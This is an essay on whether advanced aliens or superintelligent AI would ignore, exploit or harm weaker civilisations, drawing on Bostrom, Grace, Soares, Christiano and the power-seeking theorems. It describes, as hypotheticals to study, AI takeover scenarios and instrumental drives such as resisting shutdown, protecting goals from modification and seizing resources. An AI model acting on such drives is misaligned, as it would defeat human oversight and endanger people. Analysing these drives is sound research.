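# Would advanced minds with very different goals want to contact or harm less advanced civilisations?

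## What is being asked, and what are the main answers?

Astronomers, philosophers and AI researchers all have reason to ask how an advanced mind would treat a much weaker civilisation. An advanced mind here means an agent, or a whole civilisation acting as one, that is far more capable than present humanity at reaching its goals. The question arises for astronomers in the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI), because any civilisation whose signals they detect may be far older than ours. It arises for AI researchers when they consider superintelligence, an artificial mind that far outperforms humans at nearly every cognitive task. Nobody has observed an encounter with either kind of mind, so the debate relies on argument and analogy.

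In December 2014, the journalist Maddie Stone posed the popular form of the question in a Motherboard article, *The Dominant Life Form in the Cosmos Is Probably Superintelligent Robots*. Most of the article was about a different claim, that the most advanced aliens are probably machines, for which she drew on a paper by the philosopher Susan Schneider. Near the end, Stone asked whether such machines would see humans as "convenient biofuel", as in *The Matrix*, or watch quietly from afar under a rule of non-interference, as in *Star Trek*. Schneider doubted both and thought they would hardly care about us. "If they were interested in us, we probably wouldn't be here," she told Stone, though this inference from our survival needs separate examination. Her "gut feeling" was that their goals and incentives differ so much from ours that they would not want to contact us. Seth Shostak, an astronomer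 at the SETI Institute, agreed. He said that people do not spend much time reading books with their goldfish but do not really want to kill them either, though the comparison is open to dispute.

The physicist Stephen Hawking had given a much darker answer. In April 2010, in a television series for the Discovery Channel, he suggested that an advanced species might use up its home planet and live in enormous ships. He reasoned that such nomads would exploit each new planet for material to build more ships and then move on (The Christian Science Monitor, *Stephen Hawking*). He compared a visit from them to the landing of Columbus, which "didn't turn out very well for the Native Americans". Khan (2010), in *Scientists weigh in on Stephen Hawking's alien warning*, noted that he had made such statements for years, and pointed to a 1996 essay. While Schneider argued from how such minds might differ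 from ours, Hawking argued from how they might resemble us. "We only have to look at ourselves", he said in a passage that appears in Centauri Dreams' *The Enigma of Contact* (2010), to see how intelligent life might develop into something we would not want to meet.

Hawking and Schneider disagreed much less about what humanity should do. Hawking thought that trying to contact aliens was "a little too risky". In a February 2015 interview, UConn Today's *Philosopher Ponders 'Alien Minds' for NASA*, Schneider opposed Active SETI, the practice of deliberately sending signals into space instead of only listening. She thought even a 1 percent chance that a superintelligence could be harmful was reason enough not to do it. Shostak, who shared her forecast, wanted to beam the entire internet into space. Schneider explained her caution in Nautilus' *It May Not Feel Like Anything To Be an Alien* (2020),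 an essay that first appeared in 2016. She wrote that a truly advanced civilisation would likely have no interest in us, but one hostile civilisation among millions could be catastrophic. A forecast about the typical advanced mind is therefore little help in deciding how much risk to take, because the risk comes from the exceptions.

### Why these writers expect machines

The argument that advanced aliens are probably machines is based on how old they are and how quickly a technological species changes.

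In *Bringing Culture to Cosmos*, Steven Dick (2003) estimated when intelligent life could first have appeared. The universe is about 13.7 billion years old, and the oldest Sun-like stars formed roughly 12.5 billion years ago, when there was already enough heavy material for rocky planets. If intelligence then took another five billion years to evolve, as Earth's history suggests, the first intelligent species could have appeared about 7.5 billion years ago, and the first in our own galaxy four to five billion years ago. Dick also collected other astronomers' estimates of the age of extraterrestrial intelligence, which range from 1.7 billion to 8 billion years.

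A civilisation could have reached these ages if it survived. Shostak gave Stone a version of the argument that requires much less time. Any signal we pick up must come from a civilisation at least as advanced as ours. Suppose the average civilisation uses radio for 10,000 years. Humanity has used it for little more than a century, so if we found a civilisation at a random moment in its radio era, there would be only about a one in a hundred chance that it was as new to radio as we are. It would almost always be older, usually by thousands of years.

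The other part of the argument is what Schneider calls the "short window observation", that by the time a society can transmit radio signals, it is probably close to upgrading its own biology. Shostak estimated that a civilisation that invents radio will have computers within fifty years, and will probably invent AI only fifty to a hundred years after that. In Scientific American's *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It*, the astronomers Martin Rees and Mario Livio likewise allowed one or two more centuries before inorganic intelligence overtakes humans, and said it might then persist for billions of years. If the biological stage is so short and the machine stage so long, an observer who comes across a civilisation at a random time will almost certainly find machines. Dick put the ratio of the biological stage to the machine stage at a thousand years to a billion,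 which makes one civilisation in a million biological.

Dick explained why a species would make the change with what he called the Intelligence Principle. It holds that improving knowledge and intelligence is the main driving force of cultural evolution, so a society that can raise its intelligence will do so, or will fail to do so "at its own peril". Schneider pointed to the advantages of computer hardware. Neurons peak at about 200 cycles a second, while the transistors in a microprocessor run at billions, and an AI can copy itself, keep backups and survive an interstellar journey. She prefers "postbiological" to "artificial" because a mind could also reach superintelligence through biological enhancement.

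All of this is conjecture, and its proponents mostly admit it. Stone called the idea very speculative. Dick conceded that no widely accepted theory of cultural evolution exists even for Earth, so he extrapolated from current trends on one planet. Rees and Livio wrote that conjectures about intelligent life have a much weaker basis than those about simple life. Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024) discusses a rival conjecture that almost all technical civilisations collapse once they adopt AI widely, after a communicating lifetime of 100 to 200 years. On that view, old machine civilisations may be rare or absent, unless the AI outlives the society that built it.

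### What goals have to do with it

Whether the aliens are machines affects what they might want. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that an alien that evolved would probably have some motives we recognise, related to food, injury, predators or offspring. A social species might also show loyalty to its group and resent free-riders. An artificial mind, he argued, need not care about any of these things for their own sake.

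Much of the vocabulary in this debate also comes from Bostrom's paper. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps with its final goals. For most people, filing a tax return is an instrumental goal, because they do it to avoid trouble that would get in the way of their other goals.

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Bostrom's example is an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, and a mind could have a huge amount of that skill and use it all to count sand. The thesis is about which minds are possible, not which are common or how hard it would be to build one with a particular goal. Bostrom says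 that giving a superintelligence goals that respect humans might be difficult in practice.

Instrumental convergence is the main reason to think we could predict some of what advanced minds would do, even if their goals can vary so freely. This is the claim that agents with very different final goals would share some instrumental goals, such as survival and acquiring resources. For example, neither the sand-counter nor an AI that wants only to calculate the digits of pi values its own existence, but each has a reason to keep itself running because it can't pursue its goal once it stops. Bostrom's claim is about what is likely for many agents in many situations, and how well it holds in particular cases is open to argument.

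### Two settings

The same question arises in two settings that differ in ways that matter.

A distant civilisation would first have to find us, and Schneider notes that our ordinary radio and radar signals are weak and quickly blend into the galaxy's natural noise. It would then have to decide that we, or something near us, justified the effort of a journey or at least a reply. Humans have had no influence over what it wants. Its goals may come from its biological ancestors, and Schneider thinks some early superintelligences might keep such goals as reproduction and survival, but a mind that keeps improving itself could become unrecognisable to us.

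A superintelligence built on Earth would already know that we exist and would not have to travel to reach us, so the answer "They would not bother to come" applies only to the first setting. It would also draw on the same planet as we do, and its makers may at first be able to alter it or switch it off, which gives it a practical reason to pay attention to them whatever its final goals. But humans also have some influence over those goals. Besides instrumental convergence, Bostrom gives two other ways to predict what a superintelligence will want, and both depend on its makers. They may succeed in giving it the goals they intended, or, if they build it as a close copy of a human brain, it may inherit human motives. Neither outcome is guaranteed, a difficulty that writers on AI call the control problem. Schneider describes it as the problem of controlling an AI that is both inscrutable and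 vastly more intelligent than we are.

She uses the control problem to link the two settings. If we cannot be confident of controlling a superintelligence that we build ourselves, we have little reason to be confident about one that strangers built. She suggests that humanity may need to develop its own superintelligence before it tries to attract the attention of anyone else's, because ours could advise us on how to recognise the others and how dangerous they are.

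### What "interest" can mean

When Schneider says that advanced aliens would not be interested in us, he could mean at least four things: contacting us, studying us, using us, or removing us. Aliens could be interested in one of these without being interested in the others. Dick thought it unlikely that postbiological minds would wish to communicate with "embryonic biologicals like humans", but he also thought that the drive for knowledge would lead them to study emerging cultures incessantly, much as anthropologists study human origins. They might be more interested in receiving our signals than in sending any. Hawking's nomads want the planet and have no need to study us or speak to us. Fred Saberhagen's fictional Berserkers, which Dick mentions as a dark possibility, are machines that seek out life to destroy it rather than to take its planet.

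Schneider's two remarks to Stone shift between these meanings. If the aliens' interest in us would mean that we "wouldn't be here", then interest must mean using or removing us. She then says that the aliens will not want to contact us, which is a different kind of interest. Neither remark covers a civilisation that only studies Earth, however long it does so.

The distinction between what a mind wants and what it does to others along the way is just as important. Indifference here means having no final goal that concerns the weaker civilisation, for good or ill. An indifferent agent may still do harm. In her 2015 interview, Schneider cited Bostrom's example of a machine that wants only to make paperclips and in the process uses human cells and destroys humanity. The machine has no malice towards us and no interest in us as people, but we are made of material it can use. Shostak's remark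 about the goldfish gives a reason to think that advanced minds would not *want* to kill us, but it does not address what their other projects would do to our environment.

### Three families of answer

One answer is that advanced minds would ignore us. Schneider and Shostak think we are too simple to be worth the trouble. Rees and Livio argue that natural selection has in some sense rewarded the survival of the fittest, but that the later evolution of machines would not involve natural selection and so need not be aggressive or expansionist. They suggest that electronic descendants of biological civilisations might lead "quiet, contemplative lives" for a billion years. People who give this answer generally also expect advanced minds to leave us unharmed, though that takes a further argument.

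Others expect an advanced mind to treat us, or what we depend on, as resources. Hawking imagined nomadic aliens who want planets, while the hypothetical paperclip-making machine would use matter of any kind. Schneider herself describes a superintelligence that might turn all the matter in the galaxy into "computronium", matter used for computation. Such a mind could take our bodies, the Earth or the Sun's light without having any opinion of humans, but each of these possibilities needs a separate argument.

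The remaining family of answers holds that our intelligence or consciousness would affect how an advanced mind acted. It might regard us as a future rival and attack before we became dangerous. It might want to learn from us, as Dick supposed, or see something to gain from bargaining with us. It might also care what happens to us. Schneider suggests that this could depend on whether the mind is conscious, since a conscious AI could use its own experience to recognise the capacity for experience in us, while a machine without an inner life might see nothing in us to value.

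A single mind could move from one of these attitudes to another. A superintelligence on Earth might take people seriously while they could still switch it off, and afterwards ignore them or use the land they live on.

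## Do the comparisons with goldfish, ants and conquered peoples hold?

Shostak's comparison with goldfish and Hawking's with Columbus both sound plausible, but they lead to opposite forecasts. A comparison supports a forecast only if the two cases are alike in the ways that decide how the stronger side behaves. The popular comparisons differ on all four of the features that matter most: how large the gap in ability is, whether the two sides can communicate, whether they share a habitat, and whether evolution has left the stronger side with any sympathy for the weaker.

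| Comparison | Gap in ability | Communication | Shared habitat | Sympathy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner and goldfish | Very large | Almost none | No, the fish has a tank | Some, since the owner chose to keep it |
| People and ants | Very large | Almost none | Yes | Little |
| People and cows or horses | Large | Simple commands | Yes, on land that people control | Some, especially for horses |
| Conquerors and conquered peoples | None in intelligence, large in weapons | Good, once interpreters exist | Yes, after the invasion | Available, but often withheld |

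### Goldfish

Shostak told Motherboard that people do not really want to kill their goldfish, which he meant as an example of a superior mind with no interest in an inferior one. But a goldfish is safe because its owner already cares about it a little. The owner chose the fish, paid for it, and keeps paying for its food and clean water. The tank also keeps the fish out of the way, so the owner never has to weigh its life against some other plan. The dispute is over whether an advanced mind would care about us even that much.

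Wild fish are a better test of indifference than pet goldfish, and people treat them very differently. In *The direct drivers of recent global anthropogenic biodiversity loss*, Jaureguiberry, Titeux and colleagues (2022) compared the main ways in which humans damage other life and found that direct exploitation, mostly fishing, did the most damage in the oceans. People who eat cod contribute to this harm without any hostility towards cod or interest in communicating with them.

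### Ants

Schneider compares humans to ants. "Would you really cross the universe to interact with an ant?" she asked in her UConn Today interview, and she wondered what humans could offer a superintelligent alien. Her question is persuasive because the alien would have to travel so far. But people do interact with ants in their own kitchens, and a superintelligence built on Earth would not have to travel to reach us.

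In *Killing the ants*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021) described how ants spread from the basement and bathrooms of his house into the kitchen drawers and the beds. He and his housemates were reluctant to kill them, so they waited for weeks, and his girlfriend tried to block one of the routes with red pepper. Eventually they put out a sugary bait containing borax, a slow poison that ants carry back to the colony. The household had more sympathy for the ants than an indifferent mind would have for us, but this only delayed the poisoning.

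Ants also come up when people discuss whether an advanced AI would trade with humans instead of killing them. A common reply is "We don't trade with ants." Katja Grace (2023), who studies the future of AI at the research group AI Impacts, argues that most people misunderstand why this is true. They assume that ants have nothing we want, or that we could take it if they did. In her view, this treats trade as a swap of existing objects, when much of its value comes from what one party can do for the other. We can kill ants and take their dirt and a few crumbs, but force gets us almost none of the work they could do, such as cleaning a pipe.

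Grace lists many jobs that ants could do for us, such as cleaning crevices and the outsides of tall buildings, carrying glue to a crack inside a pipe, tunnelling under a garden without damaging the lawn, and checking for smoke inside a wall. Farmers have used ants against other pests since about 400 AD. Ants could also leave our houses, which would take no skill and save us the trouble of killing them.

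Grace then estimates whether the ants would be worth their wages. An ant eats about 2 milligrams a day, so a colony of a million needs about 2 kilograms of food a day, which costs around $3 if they accept sugar. She raises this to $5 to tempt them away from foraging. She bases their output on meat ants, which take weeks to strip a carcass. If a colony strips a 1.5-kilogram bandicoot (a small marsupial) in three weeks, it moves about 70 grams a day. Grace guesses that the crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria weigh less than a 50-gram bread roll, so the colony could keep the floor clean for $5 a day, while a human cleaner costs about $35 an hour. These are rough guesses, and sweeping a floor is one of the jobs where ants have the least advantage over people.

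If both sides could gain from trade, something else must prevent it, and Grace thinks the obstacle is communication. We cannot tell ants what we want or that we would give them something in return. They may also lack the concepts to understand an offer, or the memory to keep a promise made five minutes earlier. Basic trade would require little of this. If we could just tell them that a plate of honey would appear in the garden once they had all left the house, both sides would be better off.

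Grace concludes that the comparison fails on the most important point, because an AI could communicate with us. She considers the objection that an AI's thoughts might be so far above ours that it would regard real communication as impossible. She answers that two parties can strike a useful bargain without sharing all their concepts, and that "Go over there and we won't kill you" requires very few shared concepts. Her point is strong for a superintelligence built on Earth, since AI systems already converse in human languages. It is weaker for a distant civilisation, which would share no language with us and might have to wait centuries for each reply.

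Grace also sees a difference that is less favourable to us. Ants can do many things that humans cannot, whereas an AI may eventually be able to do everything that humans can. She thinks AI could become very powerful before that happens, so people might stay useful for some niche tasks for a while. She wonders whether an AI would want to trade with ants for longer than with us, since it could probably work out how to talk to them.

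The main objection to her argument is that a sufficiently capable party can replace the weaker one instead of hiring it. Nate Soares, who works on the risks of advanced AI, wrote *But why would the AI kill us?* partly in response to Grace. He argued that an AI would stop trading with us once it could rearrange our atoms into a better trading partner, or into a machine it would not have to pay. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a colony of talking ants charges $5 a day to clean a cafeteria, and then somebody builds a swarm of tiny robots that does the job for $1. The ants lose the work, and they may also lose their nest if it is where the robots need to recharge. Comparative advantage, the principle that trade can benefit both sides even when one is better at everything, does not remove this danger, because it does not protect the weaker side's property.

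Grace's honey example is harder to answer this way, because a robot can't leave in the ants' place. The stronger party will still compare the price of the honey with the price of poison. Carlsmith's girlfriend tried to lure the ants outside with peanut butter and honey at around the time the household put out the bait, but she couldn't tell them that this was an offer or what would happen if they stayed. If the ants had understood, they could have left in time, but they would still have had to trust the household to keep its side of the bargain.

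### Cows and horses

People who doubt that an AI would wipe us out sometimes point out that humans are far more powerful than cows and have not killed them all. Soares replied that cows survive because we cannot yet turn their matter into anything more useful to us than a cow, and that their numbers might collapse once lab-grown meat becomes good enough. He gives horses as an example of what happens when animals stop being useful. Their population fell dramatically after the invention of the car, and he thinks the rest survived because some people like horses.

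This describes domesticated animals fairly well, but not the many wild creatures that people neither use nor like, such as most beetles, which survive because nobody has needed the space they live in. Soares does not expect an AI to leave us alone in the same way, because he thinks it would have a use for all the energy within its reach, including the energy in living things. The example of the horses does not support this claim about resources.

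Usefulness is also poor protection. A farmer who depends on cattle makes sure there will be cattle next year, but kills most of the animals while they are young. If an advanced mind kept humans for some purpose, the population could be large and secure while its members had no say over how they lived or when they died.

People may also change the animals they like. They have bred dogs and horses to suit their tastes for thousands of years. In a discussion below his post, Soares suggested that an AI that cared slightly about something like humans might build an improved imitation of us, much as people who set out to preserve nature might adjust it to their liking. He would not count that as humans surviving.

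### Conquered peoples

Hawking's comparison with Columbus differs from the others because the people Columbus met in the Caribbean were as intelligent as his crew. The Europeans had steel and guns, and they brought diseases to which the inhabitants had no immunity. The two sides could learn each other's languages, and Europeans traded and made alliances with many of the peoples they later subdued. Grace is right that communication makes a bargain possible, but the weaker side here could bargain and still lost most of what it had.

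The similarity between conquerors and conquered peoples made matters worse, because both were human and almost everything one side owned was useful to the other. Settlers could farm the same land and eat the same crops, they valued the same gold, and they could force the people they defeated to work in mines and fields. An advanced mind might not need human labour if it had better machines, or farmland if it did not eat.

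Near-equals can also fight back, which gives an invader a reason to threaten and kill them. In a comment on Soares's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano made a similar point about AI takeover, in which AI systems seize effectively all power on Earth against their developers' intentions. A very powerful AI could easily make sure that humans never seriously inconvenienced it. A weaker one might have to carry out threats to make people back down, or might have to kill them to be sure they were harmless. Christiano thought the most likely cause of human extinction after a takeover was war between rival AI systems. In such a war, a few days' lead could decide who ended up with most of the resources, so each side might seize what humans needed to live. The European empires also took territory partly to keep it from one another.

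So the comparison with conquest fits an AI only somewhat stronger than we are, or several competing AIs, better than it fits a billion-year-old civilisation. Hawking, however, used it to describe aliens with enormous ships.

The comparison with conquered peoples also assumes that aliens would have human motives. In *If extraterrestrial intelligence exists, it is unable to recognize humans as intelligent*, Szocik and Abylkasymova (2022) include this among the ways people wrongly picture aliens as beings that want, plan, fight and conquer as humans do. The criticism is fair for gold, glory and religious conversion, which mattered a great deal to the conquistadors but need not matter to aliens. It is less convincing about resources in general, because a mind with no human motives could still want matter and energy if instrumental convergence holds. The example of Columbus doesn't support that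 claim, though, because his motives were human.

### Would they know that we are intelligent?

All the comparisons so far rest on the assumption that the stronger party can tell what kind of creature it is dealing with. Szocik and Abylkasymova question this too. They ask what would follow if aliens more intelligent than humans travelled to Earth and did not recognise us as intelligent. Most people assume that such visitors would, since a greater intelligence ought to contain a lesser one.

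Its main illustration is fish. Humans tend to associate high intelligence with building a technological civilisation, which fish have not done, but fish might be as intelligent as we are on some scale we have never thought of. Aliens could make the same mistake about us and not recognise our buildings, radio signals or equations as the work of intelligent beings.

The paper gives two main reasons why aliens might not share our science. The first is that human intelligence, according to the paper, evolved to make up for our lack of natural weapons and defences, so aliens with different bodies may solve by other means the problems that we solve by thinking. The second, taken from feminist philosophy, is that the way a being understands the world may depend on its place in society as well as its biology, and alien societies may be as unfamiliar to us as alien bodies.

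The title claims that aliens would be "unable" to recognise us, but these reasons only show that they might be. Even that is hard to reconcile with their ability to build a starship, which takes great skill at predicting how things behave. Visitors would see satellites change orbit and radio stations go silent in wars. They could treat all this as a natural growth, like a coral reef, but they would predict it much better by supposing that something on Earth had goals and made plans. Humans are meant to be the example of a species that misses intelligence in others, but people have noticed that crows use tools and that octopuses solve puzzles. Even according to the paper, the comparison with fish is imperfect, because the fish brain cannot support some functions that ours can.

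Its discussion of the consequences is more useful. Szocik and Abylkasymova expect that such aliens would be morally indifferent to us. They think this could be safer than being recognised as intelligent, because aliens who did not see us that way would have no reason to destroy us as a future rival. They might even protect life on Earth for its own sake, as space agencies try not to contaminate other planets with microbes. But a landing could kill people the way traffic kills insects, without anyone on board thinking about it. Aliens who feared any life that might one day become intelligent could also wipe it all out in advance. Szocik and Abylkasymova recommend that humanity avoid detection.

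The optimistic half of this argument also assumes that aliens who overlooked our intelligence would see nothing they wanted on Earth. They could want something here without considering our intelligence, just as a logger can want trees without considering how intelligent the birds are.

Carlsmith's thought experiment shows how far such harm could go. Humans believe they are the only conscious beings in the world, until a scientist invents the microscope and finds a film of slime on every surface. The slime turns out to be a civilisation, with art and religion, of creatures whose nervous systems are more complex than ours. People have been crushing them for centuries by dancing on the grass. The humans did this harm because they could not see the creatures, and greater intelligence would have helped only if they had thought to look.

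A superintelligence built on Earth could hardly make this mistake, since its makers would be human and it would probably have learned from human writing. But recognising that an animal is intelligent doesn't guarantee treating it well. Farmers raise pigs for slaughter even though most people accept that pigs are clever.

### How humans treat other species

It is easy to pick an individual comparison that suits a conclusion, but harder to be selective with figures on how humans have treated other mammals as a whole. Those figures show a mixture of use, neglect and care. According to Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world's mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025), humans make up 36 percent of the weight of all living mammals, livestock and pets 59 percent, and wild mammals 5 percent. Cattle alone make up 38 percent, more than humans.

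*The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025) estimates that wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes in the 1850s, roughly as much as humans and their domesticated mammals combined. Humans and the mammals they found useful enough to domesticate now weigh about 1,100 million tonnes. Wild mammals have fallen to about 60 million tonnes, according to Weizmann USA's *Protecting Our Planet*.

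The figures for wild mammals are uncertain. Researchers have global population counts for only about 6 percent of land species and use a statistical model for the others, though the counted species make up most of the weight. A rival method gives 55 million tonnes for just 158 species. Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) reject this result in *Reply to Santini et al* because it implies far more animals than most scientists believe exist. Even if the rival method is right, wild mammals still make up less than a tenth of the total.

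Much of the decline since 1850 came from deliberate killing. Our World in Data reports an estimate of 50 million tonnes for wild land mammals in 1850, which leaves about 150 million for whales, seals and other marine mammals. The total weight of marine mammals has since fallen by about 70 percent, or some 105 million tonnes, which is about three quarters of the loss among all wild mammals. Nautilus' *Humans Have Upended the World’s Balance of Mammals* (2025) attributes the marine decline to industrial whaling and other heavy hunting. These figures may understate the share lost on land, because the researchers assumed that land species without historical records had stayed constant. Although the killing was deliberate, the whalers wanted oil and meat and had nothing against whales.

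On land, most of the harm comes from taking over habitat. Jaureguiberry and colleagues drew on 163 studies that each compared at least two causes of biodiversity loss. Changes in land and sea use ranked first, mainly because farming has spread and intensified. Direct exploitation, which includes fishing, logging and hunting, came second. The difference between the two was statistically significant on land but not for the world as a whole, and nearly 30 percent of the individual comparisons went against the overall ranking. *LIFE*, a paper on mapping extinction risk, cites figures from the IUCN Red List, the standard register of threatened species, showing that agriculture threatens 70 percent of land vertebrate species and logging 46 percent, though neither activity requires anyone to want a species gone.

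Recorded extinctions were often even less intentional. Stolte (2025), in *Extinction rates have slowed across many plant and animal groups, study shows*, describes research by Kristen Saban and John Wiens on 912 species that died out in the past 500 years. Most of them lived only on islands, where invasive species were the most frequent cause. Many seem to have died out because of the rats, pigs and goats that people brought. In a separate study, Wiens and Saban (2025), in *Recent extinctions of plant and animal genera are rare, localized, and decelerated*, found that 102 of the 22,760 genera (groups of closely related species) that conservationists have assessed had disappeared since 1500. About three quarters of those lived only on islands. An advanced mind could likewise do most of its damage through something it brought or released, without meaning to harm us.

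People also spend money and effort to keep other species alive. Wiens told Stolte that this is one reason extinction rates in several groups have fallen since the early 1900s, and that other studies show such spending works. Nautilus reports that the total weight of marine mammals began to recover after the International Whaling Commission halted the industrial hunting of great whales in 1986. Most of the loss had happened by then, but only about 2 percent of marine mammal species have gone extinct since the 1850s. A stronger species can therefore spare nearly every kind of creature and still destroy most of the individuals. Similarly, an advanced mind that made sure humanity survived might preserve only a small remnant of it.

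It is hard to say what this record implies for an advanced mind. Humans displace wild animals largely to make room for farms, and a distant civilisation that lives on starlight would not need farmland. A superintelligence on Earth might want the land for power plants and factories, and without the sympathy that leads people to pay for conservation, it could treat us worse than we have treated whales. But it might be efficient enough to need far less room than we do.

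### Why the comparisons give no probabilities

A single example can refute a claim about what always or never happens. The example of Carlsmith's housemates shows that a stronger party can kill without being hostile, and pet horses show that a weaker party can survive after it stops being useful. Comparisons, such as the one with rats on a ship, can also reveal mechanisms that people might overlook.

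We cannot use these comparisons to estimate how likely each mechanism is. The stronger party is human in every case, so adding another animal to the list would only add evidence about how humans behave. The ants, the cows and the whales all met a species that eats meat, needs land and feels some sympathy for other creatures, and these traits account for much of what happened to them. If humans had spared nine out of every ten weaker species, that record would help predict how they would treat another one, but it would not mean that we had a 90 percent chance of being spared by a mind whose goals are nothing like ours.

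## How would a mind with unknown goals decide whether we deserve attention?

Comparisons with ants, cows or conquered peoples all describe human behaviour, so a forecast about a mind unlike ours needs another starting point. One option is to ask what a capable agent would have reason to do whatever its final goals were. The best-known answer is instrumental convergence. It leads to the more practical question of how a mind decides which things deserve its attention and how much to give them, since even a mind with very strange goals has to make that choice.

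### What we can predict without knowing the goal

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that AI systems with harmless goals could still do harm. He expected sufficiently advanced systems of any design to share certain "drives", tendencies that will be present unless somebody deliberately counteracts them. Such systems would try to improve themselves, protect their goals from modification, keep themselves from harm, and acquire resources. He also allowed for exceptional systems that would want to change their own goals. Bostrom's later list is nearly the same but adds better technology.

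In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow imagines a superintelligence named Sia whose goals we do not know. Suppose she wants to put the Nike logo on the face of the Moon. Like Bostrom's sand-counting AI, she has a reason to survive. She is also more likely to succeed if she keeps wanting the logo, so she has a reason to stop anyone from rewriting her goals. More energy, rockets and knowledge would help too. Many other goals would give her similar reasons, and Bostrom inferred that many intelligent agents would probably try to survive, protect their goals, and gain resources and knowledge.

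The last step of the argument concerns other agents, who already hold some of the resources Sia could use and might try to stop her. Bostrom concluded that an agent with even a harmless-sounding goal could have reason to take as many resources as possible and to eliminate potential threats.

Lane, in *Self-Preservation and Information*, applies this reasoning to aliens. He argues that we can know nothing about a distant civilisation's ultimate goals, but can expect it to protect itself and gather resources. He then treats these as its only goals, because he thinks its ultimate goals are unlikely to affect us unless they explicitly involve less advanced civilisations. But a goal can affect us without explicitly involving us. For example, Gallow imagines an AI that wants to reshape the Earth into a tetrahedron, which we would not survive.

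### What the theorems prove

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) expresses part of the argument mathematically, using a standard model from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards. The model has a finite number of states, actions that move the agent between them, and a reward for each state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy is one that earns the agent as much reward as possible over time.

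They defined power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. To measure the power of a state, they averaged over many possible reward functions:

power of state s = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of (V*(s) − R(s))

Here V*(s) is the most reward that an agent starting in s could collect. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for s itself, because the agent is already there. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and the fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A shutdown state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average of one random draw. A state from which the agent can settle permanently in either of two places has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. The extra option therefore raises the reward we can expect the agent to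 collect, even before we know what it wants.

Turner and colleagues' main theorems concern which actions are best for "most" reward functions. They take a reward function, swap its rewards between states in every possible way, and count how many of the results favour each action. For example, an agent might have to end up permanently in the kitchen, in the garden or switched off, with rewards of 3, 2 and 1 assigned to these outcomes. Of the six possible assignments, two give the highest reward to being switched off, and the other four make staying on better. In Pac-Man, a ghost can send the player straight to a "game over" screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of possible outcomes open. For most reward functions, an agent that maximises its long-run average reward should therefore avoid dying immediately, even though few of those functions resemble the game's real scoring.

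These results rest on strong assumptions. The agent must act optimally in a finite world whose state it can always observe, and the larger set of options must contain a copy of the smaller one. Turner and colleagues only conjectured that such agents would also accumulate resources at the expense of others. They wrote that they did not yet formally understand when seeking power would disempower other agents, which is the question that matters most to a weaker civilisation.

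Turner and Prasad Tadepalli relaxed the assumption of optimal behaviour in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). They found a similar tendency to seek power in many decision-makers whose choices we could redirect by changing a setting, including any whose choices depend on the expected utility of outcomes. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), adds that the theory predicts trained systems will tend to seek power only insofar as they actually optimise the reward they were trained on.

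### How much of the argument survives criticism?

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that we learn little about any actual agent by counting swapped reward functions. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. If we swapped the values he gives to these outcomes, he would rob her, and if we added blackmail and murder to the possible outcomes, most of the possible swaps would make him a criminal. But he was never likely to end up with those values, and adding more crimes does not make that more likely.

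He also describes a problem he calls Dreamland. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with a huge network of states that the agent can never leave and where it can only count sheep. If the network is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there. Designers would then have an easy way to make an agent harmless. If we reply that a clever agent would see that the sheep-counting states are much alike, we admit that the number of states was a poor guide to its behaviour.

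I find no way to get probabilities from the counting argument. Turner and colleagues partly anticipated this problem, noting that some reward functions may be more likely than others and that AI designers usually try to specify good ones.

Thorstad adds that a superintelligence trained on human writing would probably learn enough morality to prefer shutting down to disempowering humanity. As evidence, he asked the chatbot GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused on moral grounds. A chatbot's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence about what a far more capable system would do with real power. The argument also doesn't apply to aliens, who would not have learned from human writing.

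Gallow argues that something can be useful to have without being rational to pursue. A billion dollars would help him achieve his ends, but he won't try to become a billionaire because the attempt would take too much time and would probably fail. Similarly, if Sia, his hypothetical superintelligent AI, only wants to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to develop new technology or collect your atoms would delay the delivery.

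He then supposes that Sia's desires are a random draw from all possible desires. In a single decision between two acts, she is as likely to prefer one as the other. With three or more acts, he finds a bias towards those that leave less to chance, but it may be small. In his illustration, the odds of her preferring each of three acts change from an even split to 38, 33 and 29 percent. He also finds biases towards keeping her present desires and towards acts that give her more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival or resources, and notes that a disruptive agent might leave more to chance by living than by dying.

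However, even odds between any two plans do not rule out convergence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Sia has 100 possible plans and 90 of them begin with building a power station. If each plan is equally likely to be her favourite, there is a 90 percent chance that she will build one. In a reply to critics, Gallow accepted that Sia is more likely to choose an early act if it appears in more plans, but noted that such an act may also leave more to chance, which would make her less likely to choose it. He did not know which effect would be larger. His assumption that Sia's desires are drawn at random is also questionable, because it implies that her desire for one possible world is no guide to her desire for a similar one. An agent that likes paperclips, for example, will probably like most worlds that are full of them.

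Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds more truth in the argument. He describes an agent's power as the range of probabilities it can give to different outcomes. If a new position keeps all the agent's old options and adds others, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose it. If the position widens the range in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it. Survival usually qualifies, because a living agent can still do nothing and get roughly the result it would have got by dying.

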